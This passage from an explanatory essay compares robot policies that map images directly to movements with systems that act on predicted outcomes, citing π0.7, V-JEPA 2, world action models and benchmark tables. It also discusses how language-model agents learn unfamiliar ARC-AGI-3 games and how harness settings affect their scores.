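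This conflicts less with Goldstein and Levinstein's case than it might seem. Van Dijk and colleagues reject the demand for "real" understanding beyond anything that could affect what people observe. They don't object to looking for patterns of activation inside a model, and they cite the work on Othello as evidence that models do more than repeat their training data. Goldstein and Levinstein need only the sense of "representation" in which a rat's place cells can register the wrong arm of a maze.

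The two groups differ over how much a system's internal states matter. If attributing knowledge is only a tool for predicting behaviour, then two systems that behave alike should be credited with the same knowledge, whatever their internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss this view, which they call interpretationism, but their main case rests on internal states that cause behaviour. Examining those states has a practical advantage, because it can suggest how a system will behave in circumstances where no one has yet observed it. For instance, an intervention on Othello-GPT gives a reason to expect sensible moves from positions it has never been given.

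A pragmatist can accept that reason, because it concerns prediction. She can also explain what is wrong with the claim that the taxi network knows Manhattan. Someone who believed it would usually be right to trust the network's directions on an ordinary day, but would wrongly expect it to find another way round a closed street. They would do better to think of the network as having learned the usual routes.

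## Robots and software agents with and without explicit world models

A robot in somebody's kitchen has to deal with sticking drawers and people who move the cup it was reaching for. To prepare robots for this, some engineers train a network to turn camera images directly into arm movements. Others train a network to predict what will happen, and use the predictions to choose movements. By late 2026 both methods worked well enough for researchers to compare them on the same tasks.

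### From images straight to movements

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", and produces commands for a robot's motors. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, so it can recognise objects such as sponges before any robot training. They then train it to copy recorded robot movements. Google's RT-2 (2023) worked this way, treating movements as tokens like words, and so do its later Gemini Robotics models.

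The American company Physical Intelligence makes a series of VLAs called π. According to *π0.5* (2025), the model of that name cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a successor from April 2026. This model receives views from up to four cameras, a few seconds of visual history, the robot's joint positions and some text. It produces the next 50 steps of movement, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them, usually half a second's worth or less, before the model plans again.

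The training data included clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones, so a network that copied all of it would learn bad habits along with good ones. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot had made a mistake. When they ran the robot, they asked the network for quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, the network trained with these labels kept improving as they added poorer recordings, while a network trained without the labels could get worse.

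π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time at tasks in its training data, and between 60 and 80 per cent of the time at new tasks or familiar tasks on a new robot. In one test it folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, though all its laundry data came from smaller robots. It succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who were also using those arms to fold shirts for the first time, managed 80.6 per cent.

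It did much less well at long, unfamiliar jobs. It failed when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but could do most of the job when a person talked it through each step with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues say they can't be sure which tasks were really new, because so much data might include a related skill under another label. The variety of the data mattered, since removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

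### Acting on predicted outcomes

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of it. It predicted abstract features of the missing parts instead of their pixels. Meta's researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach a version of it how an arm's movements change a scene. To use this version, a person supplies a picture of the goal, and the system repeats four steps:

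1. It generates many short sequences of possible movements.
2. It predicts the features of the scene that each sequence would produce.
3. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal picture.
4. It carries out the first movement and looks again.

The robot picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. But it took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, and the researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well.

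Dreamer 4, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, learned to predict the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play, then improved its policy by practising inside its own predictions, without playing the real game. When tested in the real game, it found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of attempts, a task that can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. That rate is low, but versions that only copied the recorded players did worse. This kind of practice is attractive for robots because mistakes made in a prediction don't damage anything. *VLAW* (2026) applies the idea to a VLA, alternately improving the policy and the world model, and reports gains on all five kinds of task tested.

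World action models, the systems that robot researchers discussed most in 2026, start from a network that generates video. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues for them on the grounds that the networks underneath VLAs learned to describe the world, not to predict how it changes when a robot acts. NVIDIA has a stake in this argument because it sells the hardware and offers its own video model. One reason for the interest in world action models is that video is far easier to collect than robot data, so NVIDIA could train its model on 348 million videos of things moving but only 8 million samples of action.

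*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference using probabilities. A VLA learns P(action | present). Many world action models first learn P(future | present), to predict what the scene will look like next, and then P(action | present, future), to predict which movement would get from the present scene to the future one. The second part is fairly easy to learn, and ordinary video without robots helps with the first.

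A prediction of this kind shows only the future that the robot is about to bring about, like the plans inside the Sokoban agent, so strictly speaking it is not yet a world model. V-JEPA 2, Dreamer 4 and some world action models can predict the results of different actions. One of these world action models, Cosmos-Policy, also estimates how good a predicted future would be, so it can compare several before the robot moves.

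### Both methods on the same tasks

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* claims that DreamZero, a world action model, generalises more than twice as well as the best VLAs to new tasks and surroundings on real robots. Zhang and colleagues, mainly at Huawei, ran a broader comparison in simulation but left out DreamZero because it was too expensive to retrain and run. They took tasks that the systems had been trained to do and changed one thing at a time, such as the lighting or the robot arm's starting position. The table gives the success rates of π0.5, a VLA, and the best world action model in each set of tasks.

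| What changed | Two arms: π0.5 | Two arms: LingBot-VA | One arm: π0.5 | One arm: Cosmos-Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.4 | 92.1 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
| Camera position | 45.6 | 28.9 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Arm's starting position | 27.6 | 36.2 | 77.5 | 63.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 74.4 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Lighting | 49.6 | 89.0 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| Background | 71.7 | 91.3 | 94.6 | 88.9 |
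| Noise in the image | 64.9 | 80.9 | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Extra objects | 56.8 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 82.2 |
| All changes together | 58.6 | 74.2 | 85.7 | 82.2 |

With two-armed robots, the world action model coped much better than π0.5 with changes in light and clutter. In the cases Zhang and colleagues describe, π0.5 knocked into a hammer when the image was noisy, and it missed a block and never recovered when the lighting changed. With one-armed robots, however, π0.5 had the highest overall score of all the systems they compared.

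The predictive systems handled changes in geometry poorly. LingBot-VA succeeded in fewer than a third of attempts when the camera moved, and in little more than a third when the arm started in a different position. Training on many videos is evidently not enough for a network to locate its own arm. X-VLA, a direct policy, succeeded in 89.7 per cent of one-arm attempts from a new starting position. Cosmos-Policy's predicted images also became badly distorted against some unusual backgrounds, and a robot that acts on a distorted prediction is likely to move wrongly.

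Zhang and colleagues think varied training data can make up for the lack of a predictor. π0.5 learned from several kinds of robot, 400 hours of household work and a good deal of web data, while Cosmos-Policy needed only 185 demonstrations after its video training. But LingBot-VA learned from 16,000 hours of robot data, so its success is poor evidence that prediction reduces the amount of training data needed. The systems also differed in size and design, so the comparison can't show how much of any gap in performance was due to prediction.

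Predicting the future also takes time. π0.5 needed 63 milliseconds to produce 50 steps of movement, and Cosmos-Policy needed 390 milliseconds to produce 16. LingBot-VA took 5.2 seconds with the settings used for its two-arm scores in the table. Its faster setting for real robots takes about half a second, but a cup knocked off a table can fall to the floor in less time. Rodney Brooks complained of much the same problem in 1970s robots.

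Adding prediction to a policy and changing nothing else gives a cleaner measure of what prediction contributes. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposed eight possible movements, and a separate world model predicted the result of each and picked one. Success on sixteen tasks rose from 65 to 77 per cent, and no task got worse. With an untrained world model, the robot did worse than the VLA alone, so the improvement came from what the trained model had learned about how things move. On seven tasks with room to improve, the world model achieved 82 per cent of the gain that a perfect simulator would have given.

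The world model raised success from 25 to 49 per cent on variants of familiar objects, but success with new objects or new movements stayed near zero with or without it. Accurate predictions don't help much if all eight proposals are bad. A planner that generated its own movements, as V-JEPA 2 does, might do better, but it would have to search through far more of them.

Other studies suggest that design details matter a great deal. *OpenWAM* (2026) found that predicting the future and choosing actions helped each other only if the network reserved enough capacity for actions and had an explicit path from the predictions to the actions. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) concluded that the best way to add prediction to a VLA depends on task length, how different the scene looks from training, and the number of demonstrations. A fairly separate predictor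 generally worked better for long or fast-changing tasks, but a closely integrated one did as well or better in some simpler settings.

The two approaches have also begun to merge. π0.7 is a direct policy, but it can also take as input a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, produced by a separate image-generating model. In the training data, robots always moved food from the fridge to the microwave. When Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the pictures were critical to success. They also improved its shirt-folding on the unfamiliar arms. On short new tasks, such as wiping a pair of headphones, π0.7 did about equally well without them.

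### Language models in unfamiliar games

Agents built on large language models usually have no separate simulator. They read a description of the situation, reason in text and choose an action. Some researchers now use them to control robots. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) connects OpenAI's GPT-6 to a robot through general-purpose tools, without a vision-language-action model or a world action model in between. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a better test of whether such agents can learn how an unfamiliar world works.

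ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few controls, and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people with no preparation had solved all 135 environments, while the best AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had scored 0.37 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, later put the best launch score at 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6.

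These scores depend on how many actions an agent takes, so they are not the share of games solved. The score on each level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human standard scores 0.25 on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking longer does not lower the score. The formula is meant to reward an agent that works out the rules over one that presses buttons until something happens.

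Scores rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter harness, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. Much of Astra's difficulty therefore seems to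 have been in retaining what it had learned rather than learning it.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same pattern. It scored 7.8 per cent when its reasoning was discarded after each action and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI retained it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows Sol solving all six levels. The agents in the forked corridor also did badly without memory.

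A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of a task. With one hand-written harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's designers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one. Much of the understanding of the first game presumably belonged to the designers. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, therefore objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided companies report them.

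### Rules written down and checked

ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded the rules of each game in a compact code it had made up, along with the positions of objects and unfinished plans. One note listed each control's coordinates and what it did, and another listed, in order, which parts of a mechanism to lengthen or shorten. The note about the controls is a small piece of a world model because it records the effects of actions, whereas a list of positions is only a state map.

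Astra went further with a harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then a second with rules for fighting, and a third for guards who moved. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This is good evidence that an agent can form hypotheses about the rules and test them. The programs are also explicit world models, although no engineer supplied them. The winner of an ARC Prize (2026) award for open-source entries also treated each game as a programming problem, using a small language model.

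The number of actions supports the same conclusion. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize found that AI models either failed to grasp a game or, once they had grasped it, played about as efficiently as people. A learner like the Q-learner in the maze would improve more gradually. ARC Prize had expected that models, even when they succeeded, would need much more exploration than people.

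However, a model might write down a rule and then act on something else, so its notes don't prove how it chooses its moves. Leela's chess network similarly encoded winning moves that it did not play. Researchers could test whether a model uses its notes by changing a rule in them to a false one and checking whether its next moves changed accordingly. This would be the same kind of test as editing the board inside Othello-GPT, but much easier because researchers can read the notes directly.

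It is also hard to know how unfamiliar the games were. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes tests of Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. In a game built from common elements, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it must have recognised the type of game rather than discovered the rules by experiment. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks this fits a model trained on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and Astra came out later still.

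The games are also simpler than a kitchen because their rules never change and involve no chance. An agent that has seen once what a control does in a given situation knows what it will do next time. A robot that pulls a drawer once has learned much less, because the drawer may stick tomorrow. ARC Prize itself says that the games lack the complexity of the real world and that Astra's score doesn't make it a human-level general intelligence.

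### What would count for each view

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when it developed V-JEPA 2, has argued for years that intelligent machines need explicit predictive models. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he described an agent that predicts the results of possible actions, scores how undesirable each result would be and chooses the action with the lowest score. Such an agent can be given a new goal by changing only how it scores results. He noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and suggested that this is because she already knows how objects move.

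LeCun has also argued that systems which produce one step after another will accumulate errors. If each step has a probability *e* of being wrong, the probability that all *n* steps are right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, this probability is 37 per cent after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent and can't be undone. A robot that drops a sponge can see it on the floor and pick it up. The argument also applies to long chains of prediction, where each imagined step starts from the last one and the robot can't use observations to correct errors until it looks again.

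The success of world action models only partly supports LeCun. He thinks it is wasteful to predict every detail of an image, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, and prefers to predict abstract features, as V-JEPA 2 does. *What Matters for World Modeling* gives him some support, since it found that predicting features rich in meaning helped most in unfamiliar scenes, although predicting a representation made for reconstructing images was still better than predicting nothing. His larger claim would have better support if a robot that encountered a real change, such as a much heavier pan, could handle every task involving the pan after correcting only its predictor, while a direct policy given the same data needed retraining on each task. The claim would be weaker if world models kept failing to help with new objects and movements, as in the study where a world model chose among a VLA's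 proposals.

Supporters of scaling up direct policies can cite π0.5, which beat every world action model on the one-arm tasks and ran several times faster. They also don't have to decide in advance what a robot should predict. LeCun accepts that direct policies can be skilful, since he expects an agent to turn plans it uses often into quick habits. The two sides disagree about whether experience alone can cover enough situations. If it can, the benefit of adding a predictor should shrink towards zero as training data becomes more varied, even on unfamiliar tasks. The results on π0.7's short tasks already seem to fit this pattern, but those on the task of returning food to the fridge do not.

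A third group doubts that the two types of system differ much. Zhang and colleagues mention that direct policies may already model the world's dynamics implicitly. The theorem by Richens and colleagues makes that plausible for agents that meet a wide enough range of goals, but it doesn't show that any current robot does so. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) examined the internal features of both types of system and found more features related to the future in world action models than in VLAs. Its labels for the features were rough, and it describes its evidence as associative rather than causal.

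To show that the distinction between direct policies and explicit world models makes little difference, researchers would have to find that a direct policy contains predictions about actions the robot doesn't take. They would then have to change one of these predictions, for example so that the robot expects tipping a full glass to be safe, and see the robot tip the glass. Even then, an engineer might prefer a separate model because errors such as wrongly expecting a drawer to open outwards are easier to correct in it.
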